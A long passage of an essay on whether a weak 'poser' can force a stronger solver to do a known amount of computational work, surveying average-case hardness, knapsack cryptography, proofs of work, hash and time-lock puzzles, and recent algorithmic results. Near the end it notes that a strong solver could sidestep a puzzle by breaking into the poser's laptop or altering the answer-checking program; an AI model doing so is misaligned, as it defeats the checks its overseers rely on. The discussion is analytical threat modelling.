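Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, in *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?*, study a game that Yuri Gurevich proposed in 1989. A challenger picks an instance, and the solver wins if it finds a witness or if none exists. In general, nobody can quickly check whether a witness exists. The challenger can avoid this difficulty by generating the instance together with a witness, but it can do this for hard instances only if one-way functions exist. Alternatively, it can use a problem whose instances all have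 solutions, such as factoring a number completely, since every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam proved in 2020 that if some NP problem is hard on average at every large size, then either one-way functions exist or some problem whose instances all have solutions is hard on average. In Pessiland, where NP has hard-on-average problems but one-way functions don't exist, a poser could send an instance without knowing its solution and still know that the answer "there is no solution" is false. But the theorem guarantees hardness only at infinitely many sizes, possibly not all large ones, and it doesn't give the poser a particular problem to use at a practical size.

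The poser can also send many instances at once, without knowing any of the answers. Suppose fast algorithms can do little better than guess whether an instance has a solution. Then about half the instances must have one, since otherwise always giving the more common answer would beat guessing. The poser could send 300 instances and demand solutions to 100. A solver with enough computing power will find about 150. If a fast solver could regularly find 100, it could answer "yes" to those and "no" to the rest. It would be right about those 100 and about the 150 or so that have no solution, which is about 250 out of 300 and far better than guessing. Fast solvers therefore can't regularly meet the demand. A planted answer is still more convenient, because one instance is enough.

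The solver may worry that the poser might send an instance with no solution and then penalise it for failing. The poser could prove that a solution exists by revealing the planted answer, but that would leave the solver nothing to solve. *Gödel in Cryptography* (Ilango, 2025) constructs proofs that fit in a single message, never succeed for a false statement, and effectively keep the solution hidden. They depend on three unproved assumptions, one each from complexity theory, cryptography and the study of proof systems. Under stronger versions of these assumptions, every NP search problem remains about as hard in the worst case when the solver also receives a proof that a solution exists.

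### The knapsack system

When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography in 1976, they speculated that it could be based on an NP-complete problem. An early system devised by Shimon Even, Yacov Yacobi and Abraham Lempel, mentioned in the survey by Bogdanov and Trevisan, showed that this would not guarantee security. An attack that worked on every key would solve an NP-complete problem, but an efficient attack could still break almost every key.

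Ralph Merkle and Hellman published a better-known system in 1978. They used the *subset-sum* or knapsack problem, in which the solver must find weights from a list that add up to a given total. The problem is NP-complete, and a list of 100 weights has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. But some lists are easy, such as 2, 5, 9, 20, 41, where each weight is greater than the sum of all the earlier ones. To make 66, the solver must use 41, because the other weights add up to only 36. That leaves 25, which requires 20, because the smaller weights add up to only 16. The remaining 5 is on the list.

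Merkle and Hellman disguised an easy list by multiplying each weight by one secret number and keeping the remainder after division by another. With 30 as the multiplier and 83 as the divisor, the list becomes:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret weight | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 41 |
| Public weight | 60 | 67 | 21 | 19 | 68 |

To send the owner a message, someone encodes it as a choice of public weights, say the second, fourth and fifth, and sends their total, 154. The owner multiplies 154 by 36, which undoes the multiplication by 30 because 30 × 36 is one more than a multiple of 83. Dividing the result by 83 leaves a remainder of 66, and the owner recovers the message by finding which weights in the easy list add up to 66. An outsider sees only an unordered list of weights and a total, as in any subset-sum problem.

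Adi Shamir broke the system in 1982. For each public weight *a*, the secret weight is *b* = 36*a* − 83*k* for some whole number *k*. Dividing by 83*a* gives

36/83 = *k*/*a* + *b*/(83*a*).

The first few secret weights are small, so their fractions *k*/*a* are very close to 36/83, or about 0.4337. In the example, the first two are 26/60 ≈ 0.4333 and 29/67 ≈ 0.4328. An attacker knows the denominators but not the numerators, and looks for numerators that bring several of these fractions unusually close together. At full size, a handful of weights is enough, so the attacker could use a fast method that Hendrik Lenstra had recently found for whole-number problems with few unknowns.

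The attacker doesn't have to recover the original secret, because any ratio close enough to 36/83 will do. For example, multiplying the public weights by 49 and taking remainders after division by 113 gives 2, 6, 12, 27, 55, another easy list. The total 154 becomes 88, which is 6 + 27 + 55, again the sum of the second, fourth and fifth weights.

Shamir's attack takes polynomial time and works on almost all keys, but it doesn't solve subset-sum problems in general. Disguised easy lists are a tiny, unusual minority of all lists, and the NP-completeness of subset-sum doesn't imply that they are hard. Ernest Brickell later broke versions that repeated the disguise several times. A poser doesn't need the disguise, because it only has to know the answer to its own problem. It could choose random weights, pick some of them, and send the total. That would avoid Shamir's attack, but the poser would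 still need some reason besides NP-completeness to believe that its instances are hard.

### Barriers to using NP-hardness

Bogdanov and Trevisan's 2005 paper gives a simple function that is NP-hard to invert in the worst case but useless to a poser. The function takes a formula and an assignment, and outputs the formula preceded by 1 if the assignment satisfies it and by 0 if not. Inverting an output that begins with 1 means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula. But a random assignment satisfies a random clause of three terms with probability 7/8, so it satisfies 430 such clauses about once in 10²⁵ attempts. In practice every output begins with 0, and to invert it the solver only has to make one clause false.

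To prove that another function does better, theorists would normally look for a *reduction*, a method that solves every SAT instance by querying any algorithm that inverts the function on most outputs. If one existed and SAT had no fast randomised algorithm, the function would be hard to invert on average. Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that a *non-adaptive* reduction, which fixes all its queries before receiving any answers, would have an unlikely consequence: every unsatisfiable formula would have a short witness, given a little extra advice for each formula length. The polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with P and NP and adds problems with more layers of "for every" and "there is", would then collapse to its third level. The same holds for non-adaptive reductions from SAT to any average-case problem in NP.

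Bogdanov and Trevisan's proof extends one that Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow published in 1993. Suppose a reduction generates *q* random questions, all from the same distribution, about instances of some NP problem. A sceptic wants a prover with unlimited computing power to show that a formula is unsatisfiable. The sceptic runs the reduction *k* times and sends the prover all *kq* questions. The prover must give a witness with every "yes", so it can lie only by answering "no" when the true answer is "yes". The sceptic knows roughly how many answers should be "yes" (this is the extra advice), so only on the order of *q*√*k* lies can go unnoticed. If *q* = 10 and *k* = 10,000, that is around 1,000 lies among 100,000 answers. These lies can spoil at most about 1,000 of the 10,000 runs, and the rest show that the formula is unsatisfiable. Bogdanov and Trevisan removed the condition that all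 the questions come from the same distribution.

Adaptive reductions, which can use earlier answers to choose later questions, are harder to rule out. In *On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (2006), Akavia, Goldreich and colleagues announced a similar barrier for them when it is easy to compute how many inputs lead to an output. Multiplying two primes, with the smaller one first, is such a function because each product comes from exactly one input. Akavia and colleagues reported a gap in their proof in 2010, but Bogdanov and Brzuska later proved the result in *On Basing Size-Verifiable One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness*. Adaptive reductions for other functions remain possible, as do proofs that use the text of the solver's program.

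Even if we proved that NP is hard on average, we would still have to get from Pessiland to Minicrypt. Livne (2010), in *From Computational Complexity to Cryptography and to Game Theory*, found limits on one natural approach, which turns a procedure for making hard instances into one that yields a one-way function. *On Building Fine-Grained One-Way Functions from Strong Average-Case Hardness* considers a more modest goal, functions that take only a fixed polynomial factor longer to invert than to compute. Such functions could still be useful to a poser. Suppose inverting the function takes the square of the number of steps needed to compute it, and the solver's machines are a million times as fast as the poser's laptop. If the laptop computes the function in one second, using a billion steps, the solver needs 10¹⁸ steps to invert it, which takes about 17 minutes.

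Lattice problems come closest to what the poser wants. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the task is to find a short route from one point to another. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that an algorithm for random instances of this problem would also give approximate solutions to every instance of a related one. So if the worst instances of the related problem are hard, a poser can draw instances at random and expect them to be hard too. But both "yes" and "no" answers to the related problem have short witnesses, so it is unlikely to be NP-complete. A poser that uses lattices has to assume that lattice problems are hard, which P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee.

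### Short programs

In 2020, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass found a natural problem that is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. It concerns the *time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x* of length *n*, written *K*^*t*(*x*), which is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t*(*n*) steps. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

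*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) states the theorem for any fixed ε > 0 and any polynomial *t*(*n*) ≥ (1 + ε)*n*. One-way functions exist if and only if there is a polynomial *p* such that, at all large lengths, every fast randomised algorithm gets *K*^*t* wrong with probability at least 1/*p*(*n*) on a random *n*-bit string.

One-way functions make short programs hard to find because they can stretch 1,000 random bits into a million that no fast algorithm can tell from coin tosses. A program of roughly 1,000 bits can print the long string quickly, but *The program is still there, and searching for it obeys a conservation law* (2026) shows that fast algorithms have only a negligible chance of finding even a fast program half as long as the string. Liu and Pass needed a further argument to cover truly random strings.

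Their proof of the other direction gives the poser a puzzle. The poser picks a random length ℓ and a random program of ℓ bits, runs it for *t* steps, and sends ℓ and the output. The solver must find a program of ℓ bits that prints the same output within *t* steps. If a fast solver could do this reliably, anyone could find *K*^*t*(*x*) by running the solver on *x* with ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it succeeded. This works on most random strings, because each has a program only slightly longer than itself, so the poser produces it not much less often than coin tosses would.

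If any one-way function exists, this puzzle is hard often enough that the poser can make a reliable demand by sending many copies, each with a different random program. The poser doesn't have to know which other functions are one-way. But the theorem applies only to sufficiently long strings, and it gives no minimum length.

The equivalence also offers a possible way around the barriers. In 2018 Shuichi Hirahara showed how to derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness for problems of this kind, but only against algorithms that output "don't know" instead of a wrong answer. Liu and Pass need hardness against algorithms that may give wrong answers. Extending Hirahara's result to those algorithms would base one-way functions on the worst-case hardness of finding short programs. *On Nonadaptive Security Reductions of Hitting Set Generators* argues that Hirahara's method can't work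 as a reduction that accepts any solver, so the barriers don't apply to it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the newest work on Heuristica, Hirahara proved in 2021 that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then all of them can be solved in 2^*O*(*n*/log *n*) steps in the worst case. Theorists want to lower this bound to a polynomial, which they must do before they can rule out Heuristica for NP.

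Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, showed in October that the question comes down to how precisely an algorithm can judge running times. The algorithm has to separate strings that have a short program running in *t* steps from strings that have none of about that length even with more time. In the coarse version, the extra time may be any fixed power of *t*. In the fine version, it is a fixed polynomial in the string's length, added to *t*. For a string of 1,000 bits and *t* equal to a million, the coarse version might compare a million steps with a trillion, and the fine one a million with two million. (The programs may also consult a solver for a problem in the hierarchy.)

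The coarse version has a fast algorithm exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the fine version has one exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. Ruling out this form of Heuristica therefore means turning any fast coarse algorithm into a fast fine one. Goldberg and colleagues did this for algorithms that need to work only on average. They also proved that many standard techniques can't do this in the worst case, specifically those that would still work if every machine had access to the same extra source of answers. Even ruling out this form of Heuristica might not help a poser, because problems higher in the hierarchy may not have answers that the poser can check quickly.

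Quantum cryptography may be possible without one-way functions. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) asks whether NP could be hard on average while even quantum cryptography is impossible. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) gives a counterpart of the Liu-Pass theorem for one-way puzzles, in which a quantum computer produces a puzzle and its answer together. It shows that such puzzles exist exactly when it is hard to estimate the length of quantum programs that may run for about 2^(*n*/2) steps. Extending this to polynomial running times depends on a conjecture. The poser would need a quantum computer, and the usual definition of these puzzles doesn't guarantee that answers can be checked quickly.

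Another approach combines worst-case hardness with a strong cryptographic tool. *Indistinguishability obfuscation* scrambles a program so that no fast algorithm can tell which of two equally long programs it came from, if both always give the same outputs. Ilan Komargodski and colleagues showed that obfuscation and the worst-case hardness of SAT together give one-way functions. Suppose *f* turns random bits into a scrambled version of a program that always outputs "false", and a fast algorithm could invert *f*. We could then test any formula by scrambling it and running the algorithm on the result. An unsatisfiable formula is also always false, so its scrambled version looks like a typical output of *f*, and the algorithm finds random bits that produce it. No such bits exist for a satisfiable formula, so the algorithm would solve SAT on every formula.

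In 2025, Ilango and Lombardi quantified this in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity*. They assume that secure obfuscation exists and that deciding whether a circuit with *n* inputs can output "true" takes nearly 2ⁿ steps in the worst case. From this they obtain families of one-way functions that an attacker taking *T* steps can invert with probability at most *T*/2ⁿ, times a polynomial. With such a function, about 20 extra bits would cancel a solver's million-fold advantage. But known constructions of obfuscation already assume that some problems are hard on average, so Ilango and Lombardi acknowledge that using obfuscation to obtain average-case hardness looks circular.

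Their assumption about circuits predates the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, but the refutation doesn't directly contradict it. The new algorithms solve formulas with three terms per clause, and rewriting a circuit in that form adds a variable for every gate. A circuit with 100 inputs and 10,000 gates becomes a formula with about 10,100 variables. Even an algorithm that took only 2^(*v*/100) steps for *v* variables would take 2¹⁰¹ steps, twice the number of possible settings of the 100 inputs.

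## How much work a posed problem forces

None of these assumptions specifies how long the poser's instances should be. The definition of a one-way function, for example, applies only once inputs are "large enough". But premise 2 requires the amount of work to be known, so the poser has to choose a specific length and estimate how many steps an instance of that length forces the opponent to take.

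### From growth rates to step counts

Suppose the poser wants to force 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A processor that does a billion steps a second would need 38 million years. For each of four growth rates, the table gives the length *n* at which the work reaches 2⁸⁰ steps and the length at which it reaches 2¹⁰⁰, which would cancel a further million-fold advantage. Logarithms are to base 2.

| Steps to solve | *n* for 2⁸⁰ steps | *n* for 2¹⁰⁰ steps |
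|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 80 | 100 |
| 2^(*n*/log *n*) | about 770 | about 1,000 |
| *n*^(log *n*) | about 490 | 1,024 |
| *n*³ | about 107 million | about 11 billion |

A theorist would swap the two middle rows, because 2^(*n*/log *n*) eventually grows far faster than *n*^(log *n*). But it overtakes *n*^(log *n*) only near *n* = 983, so a poser that wants 2⁸⁰ steps can use shorter instances of the asymptotically easier problem.

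Growth rates also leave out constants, which can matter more than the rate itself. The rough formula for factoring given earlier, 2 to the power of the cube root of the number of digits, implies that the poser needs a number of 80³ = 512,000 digits. The usual estimate for the same method, the number field sieve, is

e^(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

steps to factor *N*, which reaches 2⁸⁰ at only about 256 digits. Even this estimate omits a correction that disappears only as *N* grows. Cryptographers therefore time the method on numbers they can factor and extrapolate from there.

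The last row still offers some hope, because a laptop can write down 107 million random symbols in about a second. A problem in P could therefore give the poser plenty of leverage if solving it took *n*³ steps while posing it and checking the answer took only about *n*.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For SAT, many theorists expected something close to the first row. Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three terms per clause, needs 2^(*cn*) steps on formulas with *n* variables. The strong version, SETH, allows longer clauses. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a clause length *k* at which no algorithm takes only 2^((1−ε)*n*) steps, so the possible improvement over trying all 2ⁿ assignments shrinks to nothing as clauses get longer.

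Both are false. OpenAI announced an algorithm on 26 October 2026 that handles any fixed clause length and even counts the solutions. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives its running time as

2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

times a polynomial in the length of the formula. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. Both companies had their results checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, and by late November there was also a simpler proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

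The exponent in OpenAI's bound eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, but only when *n* is very large. If the constant hidden in the *O* is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent drops below *n* only after *n* = 65,536 and reaches *n*/2 at *n* = 2²⁵⁶. The algorithm itself needs even larger inputs to improve on brute force. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) shows from its parameters that it tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a formula on which the new method saves a step.

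A poser therefore has no reason to change its formulas yet. The entry *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* in a list of open problems gives the best earlier guarantee for 3-SAT as about 1.307ⁿ steps, so the poser needs at least 207 variables before 2⁸⁰ steps could be necessary. A particular formula of that size may still be easy.

Even if the new algorithm were made practical, the poser could respond by adding variables. The exponent still grows almost in proportion to *n*, so doubling it takes slightly more than twice as many variables, and checking an assignment still takes one pass through the formula. With future algorithms, the exponent might grow much more slowly. Bill Gasarch, in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), on the same blog, suggests replacing ETH with the weaker conjecture that, for some *c* between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^*c*) steps. If the true exponent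 were *n*^(1/2), the poser could force 2⁸⁰ steps with 6,400 variables. If it were *n*^(1/10), the poser would need about 10¹⁹ variables, far too many for a laptop, so Gasarch's conjecture could be true without helping a poser who has only a laptop.

The refutation did remove the support for many other lower bounds. Theorists had used ETH to argue that finding *k* mutually linked points in a network takes about *n*^*k* steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. That may still be true. Fortnow also points out that the algorithm doesn't speed up subset-sum, because translating a subset-sum instance into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The best subset-sum algorithms still take roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps in the worst case. A poser would draw its weights at random, however, and for random lists Anja Becker, Jean-Sébastien Coron and Antoine Joux found a method in 2011 that takes about 2^(0.291*n*)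 steps. The poser would therefore need at least about 275 weights to force 2⁸⁰ steps, rather than the 160 implied by the worst-case figure.

### Proofs of work from problems in P

*Fine-grained complexity* studies the exact exponents in the running times of problems that have polynomial algorithms. Three problems are central to it. In *3SUM*, the solver must decide whether three of *n* given integers add up to zero, which the textbook method does in *n*² steps. In *All-Pairs Shortest Paths*, the solver must find the shortest distance between every two of *n* points in a network, which the textbook method does in *n*³ steps. In *Orthogonal Vectors*, the solver gets two lists of *n* strings of zeros and ones and must decide whether some string in the first list and some string in the second never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about *n*² steps.

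In 2018, Ball, Rosen, Sabin and Vasudevan turned these problems into proofs of work. Their assumptions concern only the worst case, so they had to find random instances that are as hard as the worst ones. For Orthogonal Vectors, they start from a formula that counts the matching pairs. For strings *u* and *v* of length *d*, the product

(1 − *u*₁*v*₁)(1 − *u*₂*v*₂) ⋯ (1 − *u*_*d* *v*_*d*)

is 1 if the strings never share a 1, and 0 if they do. Adding it up over all *n*² pairs gives the number of matches. The same sum makes sense when the entries are any numbers, so the poser fills both lists with random numbers modulo a large prime *p* and asks for the value of the sum.

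If some fast program computed this sum for most random lists, we could use it to solve any fixed instance *x*. We would choose two random instances *y* and *z*, and run the program on *x* + *ty* + *t*²*z* for *t* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each of these inputs looks random by itself, so the program gets most of them right. The sum along this curve is a polynomial in *t* of degree at most 4*d*. With *d* = 100, we could collect 2,400 values and recover the polynomial even if a third of them were wrong. Its value at *t* = 0 is the answer for *x*. The program would therefore let us solve every instance quickly, which the assumption rules out.

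The poser can't recompute the sum, so the solver also sends a polynomial in one variable that condenses half of the calculation. The poser tests this polynomial at a random point. A false polynomial agrees with the true one at only a few of the *p* possible points, so for *n* = 1,000, a false answer passes with probability below 10⁻²⁴.

Solving takes about *n*² steps, while posing and checking take about *n*, if we ignore logarithmic factors. Those factors are large in practice, because the construction sets *d* to (log *n*)² and, under the proved bounds, the solver does about *n*/(2*d*) times as much work as the poser. With a million strings in each list, *d* is 398 and the ratio is about 1,250 instead of a million. The poser can widen the gap by using *k* lists, which raises the solver's work to about *n*^*k* while checking still takes about *n*.

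One attraction of this design was that breaking it would also be a breakthrough in the theory of algorithms. In October 2026 that breakthrough arrived for two of the three problems. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) presented methods that solve 3SUM in *n*^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in *n*^2.9995, based on an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. This shows that the hardness assumptions for both problems are false. The savings are tiny, though. For a million integers, *n*^0.0008 is about 1.01, so even without any overhead the new 3SUM method would save about 1% of the work, and it would take 2¹²⁵⁰ integers to save half. But the poser has lost the reason to think that nobody will do much better. Gasarch's proposed fallback is to assume that 3SUM can't be solved in fewer than about *n*^1.5 steps, which for a million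 integers is only a thousandth of *n*².

The assumption about Orthogonal Vectors is still open, but it has lost its main support, which was SETH. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that the new SAT algorithms aren't known to speed up Orthogonal Vectors, because the known translation turns SAT into Orthogonal Vectors and not the reverse. He also proves, without relying on a conjecture, that comparing every pair of vectors is close to optimal for circuits with a fixed number of layers, though real solvers aren't limited to such circuits. Ball, Garay and colleagues, in *Towards Permissionless Consensus in the Standard Model via Fine-Grained Complexity*, used the same assumption to study how strangers on a network can agree on a common record, so their work has lost the same support.

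For unrestricted circuits, the poser has almost no proved lower bounds to use instead. As Chukhin explains, nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs circuits that grow even slightly faster than in proportion to the input. Matrix multiplication is a partial exception. Gasarch recounts in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that OpenAI found a method in October for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^2.25 steps, and proved in November that arithmetic circuits, which use only operations such as addition and multiplication, can't improve on that exponent.

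The poser could send two random *n* × *n* matrices, *A* and *B*, and demand their product *C*. To check the answer, the poser picks a random column of numbers *x* and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*, which takes about 3*n*² multiplications. But the solver's work is guaranteed to exceed the poser's by a factor of only about *n*^0.25, which is 10 for matrices with 10,000 rows and reaches a million only at 10²⁴ rows. A solver using practical methods would do more work than this minimum, but then the poser is again relying on nobody making the better methods practical.

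### Hash puzzles

Working systems mostly use a simpler kind of puzzle with no such theory behind it. A *cryptographic hash function* turns any text into a string of fixed length that looks random, and changing one character of the text changes the whole output unpredictably. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. A hash puzzle works as follows:

1. The poser sends a new random string *r* and a number *k*.
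2. The solver appends a number *s* to *r* and computes the hash of the result.
3. If the hash begins with *k* zero bits, the solver sends *s* to the poser. Otherwise it tries another *s*.
4. The poser computes the hash once and counts the zeros.

Each trial succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the solver expects to need about 2ᵏ trials. For example, suppose *r* is "Hello, world!" and *k* is 16. A solver that counts up from 0 fails on every number through 4,249, then succeeds with 4,250, because the SHA-256 hash of "Hello, world!4250" begins with exactly 16 zero bits. That takes 4,251 trials, compared with an expected 65,536, and the chance of finishing that soon is about one in 16.

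The poser doesn't need to build the problem around a known answer. If the solver may choose from many more than 2ᵏ numbers, one of them almost certainly works, and a solver that reports that none does has given up or is lying. The poser can also adjust the amount of work, since each extra zero bit doubles it.

The number of trials a solver needs is random, which makes the work less predictable. About 63% of solvers finish within 2ᵏ trials, while 5% need more than three times as many. The poser can reduce this variation by sending 64 puzzles that each require *k* − 6 zero bits. The expected total work stays the same, but the standard deviation falls from about 100% of the average to 12.5%. The poser then has to check 64 hashes instead of one.

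Researchers have misjudged how much work even simple puzzles like these require. Groza and Warinschi, in *Cryptographic Puzzles and DoS Resilience, Revisited*, examine a published bound for a related puzzle in which the solver must recover missing bits of a hash function's input. With two puzzles of three bits each, the bound gives a solver at most a 66% chance of finishing both within 11 trials. But a solver that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on for each puzzle finishes within 11 trials in 49 of the 64 possible cases, or 77%.

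Groza and Warinschi derive correct bounds for both types of puzzle and prove that no solver can beat trial and error. Their proof treats the hash function as a *random oracle*, a black box that returns a fresh random string for each new input. SHA-256 is a short public program, and nobody has proved that solvers can't exploit its structure to find solutions faster. Assuming P ≠ NP wouldn't help, because it concerns how running time grows with *n*, and SHA-256 has a fixed output length. A practical algorithm for all of NP would break hash puzzles, since *s* is a witness, but the puzzles could also be broken even if P ≠ NP. The poser has to trust that cryptographers would have found any serious weakness after years of trying.

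### Hardware and parallel work

The time needed to solve a puzzle depends on the solver's hardware as well as the number of trials. Suppose a laptop computes ten million hashes a second and a specialized machine computes a hundred trillion, about as many as a Bitcoin mining machine. A puzzle with *k* = 30 takes the laptop nearly two minutes and the specialized machine about 11 microseconds. With *k* = 53, the specialized machine needs a minute and a half, but the laptop needs over 28 years. A poser facing only the specialized machine can choose 53 without making its own work harder, because checking still takes one hash. If laptops have to solve the same puzzles, there may be no value of *k* that suits both.

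For premise 5, the cost has to be measured in money. If the special machine uses 20 joules per trillion hashes, also typical of mining hardware, and electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour, then the electricity for 2⁸⁰ hashes costs about $670,000. That is far less than "38 million years" suggests. Some designers try to narrow the gap between devices with puzzles that depend on memory access, since memory speeds differ less than processor speeds. Groza and Warinschi describe an early design of this kind by Martín Abadi and colleagues.

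A thousand machines also solve a hash puzzle a thousand times as fast as one, because each can try different numbers. This matters if the poser wants to delay the solver, but not if it wants to cost the solver money, because the total work is unchanged.

A *time-lock puzzle* is designed to force a delay. The poser multiplies two secret primes to get *m*, then asks the solver to square a number *d* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *m* each time. With *m* = 77, a starting value of 2 and *d* = 10, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each squaring needs the previous result, and no one knows how to use extra machines to skip ahead when *m* is large. The poser can skip ahead because it knows that 77 = 7 × 11. Powers of 2 modulo 77 repeat every (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 steps, and 2¹⁰ = 1024 leaves remainder 4 when divided by 60, so 2^(2¹⁰) leaves the same remainder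 modulo 77 as 2⁴ = 16.

Here only someone who knows the primes can check the answer quickly. Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan (2013), in *Publicly verifiable proofs of sequential work*, designed a version that anyone can check, but they had to assume that some hash functions are "inherently sequential". Sequential puzzles have another drawback for a poser that wants to use up a solver's resources, because they keep only one processor busy and a solver with many machines can use the rest for something else.

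### Solving many puzzles together

A poser that sets many problems needs the solver's total work to grow in proportion to the number of problems. In the random-oracle model, hash puzzles meet this requirement if each includes a fresh random string, because a trial for one string doesn't help with another. If the poser left out the random strings and sent 1,000 target outputs of the same function, the solver could compare each trial with all 1,000 targets and find its first answer about 1,000 times as fast.

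Time-lock puzzles are vulnerable if they share a modulus, because a solver that factors it once can take the poser's shortcut in every puzzle. Groza and Warinschi discuss an example with a 512-bit modulus and 2³⁰ puzzles of 2²⁰ squarings each. Solving them all honestly takes 2⁵⁰ squarings, and factoring the modulus may well take less work. They say that a 4,096-bit modulus removes the problem for any realistic number of puzzles. Factoring also lets a solver prepare look-up tables in advance.

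Ball, Rosen, Sabin and Vasudevan designed a proof of work based on Orthogonal Vectors. They proved that if the problem is as hard as they assume, a solver facing many random challenges can't reduce the total work by more than a small factor by working on them together. Their argument splits one large instance into many small ones, so a program that solved a batch too quickly would also solve the large instance faster than the assumption allows.

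### Quantum computers

Lov Grover's quantum search algorithm finds the right one of 2^*k* possibilities in about 0.79 × 2^(*k*/2) steps. For a hash puzzle with *k* = 80, that is under 10¹² evaluations instead of about 10²⁴. A quantum computer doing a million evaluations a second, far beyond anything built so far, would finish in about ten days. Adding more machines speeds up the search less than it would with ordinary computers, since a million quantum computers are only about a thousand times as fast as one.

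The poser can restore the amount of work by doubling *k* to 160, and checking is as easy as before. But a solver without a quantum computer could never solve that puzzle. Doubling *k* therefore works only if the poser knows what machines the solver has, and a solver has good reason to keep that secret.

Factoring has no such remedy. Shor's quantum algorithm needs roughly *n*³ steps to factor an *n*-bit number, so the last row of the table applies and the poser would need a 107-million-bit number. To make one, it must find two primes of about 53 million bits each. Only about one in 18 million odd numbers of that size is prime, and testing each candidate takes at least about *n*²/4 steps, so finding both primes would take about 10²³ steps. The solver needs 1.2 × 10²⁴ steps, only about 12 times as many.

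Quantum computers may also weaken fine-grained proofs of work. *Uniform Quantum Average-Case Fine-Grained Hardness of Arithmetized k-Orthogonal Vectors* (2026) leaves open how to build a quantum counterpart to the proof of work based on Orthogonal Vectors. A quantum solver should need to do less work, and the classical method of proving the answer would add too much overhead.

### Unpublished shortcuts

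All these estimates depend on the best algorithms the poser knows. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced flaws that researchers at each company had found while testing unreleased models. The flaws affect some of the cryptographic methods used online, and because they lie in the mathematics itself, correcting a program can't fix them. The companies had reported the flaws to the US government and described them as no immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

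The weaknesses don't affect the *post-quantum* standards of the US agency NIST, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027. This suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key systems that the standards replace, most of which depend on factoring or the related discrete logarithm problem. A poser that still uses factoring can't now reliably estimate how much work the solver must do. Lattice problems look safer, since several of the new standards use them and Anthropic says the weaknesses are unrelated to its recent papers on lattices.

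The refutation of ETH suggests how quickly a solver might get ahead of the public. An internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. The paper came out 11 days later, but a solver that found a practical shortcut could keep it secret for much longer. A margin of extra bits protects against a shortcut that saves a constant factor, but may do very little against a polynomial algorithm.

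### Do complexity bounds constrain a strong solver?

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that complexity theory constrains powerful agents much less than people assume. The essay responds to the claim that AI systems will gain little from extra computing power because the problems that matter are NP-hard. Branwen replies that, despite worst-case theorems, an agent can settle for approximate answers, use methods that work on typical instances, build better hardware, or change the problem. For example, planners have found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, although finding the shortest tour is NP-hard.

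Several of these ways to avoid the work fail when an opponent chooses the problem. An approximate answer does not solve a hash puzzle, because a hash with 79 zero bits fails when 80 are required. Typical instances of practical problems are often easy, but the poser can avoid them by drawing from a distribution that it believes to be hard on average. Faster hardware and more machines help the solver, but if the work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, the poser can cancel the gain by adding a few bits. Branwen's criticism is decisive against a poser that relies on NP-completeness alone, but much weaker against one that uses a well-tested hash function.

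Changing the problem is harder to prevent. Branwen lists ways the NSA has reportedly defeated encryption without solving the underlying mathematical problem, such as intercepting computers in the mail, stealing keys and inserting weaknesses into software. A solver could likewise break into the poser's laptop and copy a planted answer, or alter the program that checks answers. Hash puzzles have no planted answer to steal, but they don't protect the checking program.

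Branwen also argues that a small advantage on a task can bring a strong agent very large rewards, so *g* may be much larger for a strong solver than for a weak one. At the electricity price above, a puzzle of 80 zero bits would deter a solver that expects to gain half a million dollars, but not one that expects a billion. Eleven more zero bits would raise the bill to about $1.4 billion, enough to deter the second solver too.

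## The factoring game: computing costs in game theory

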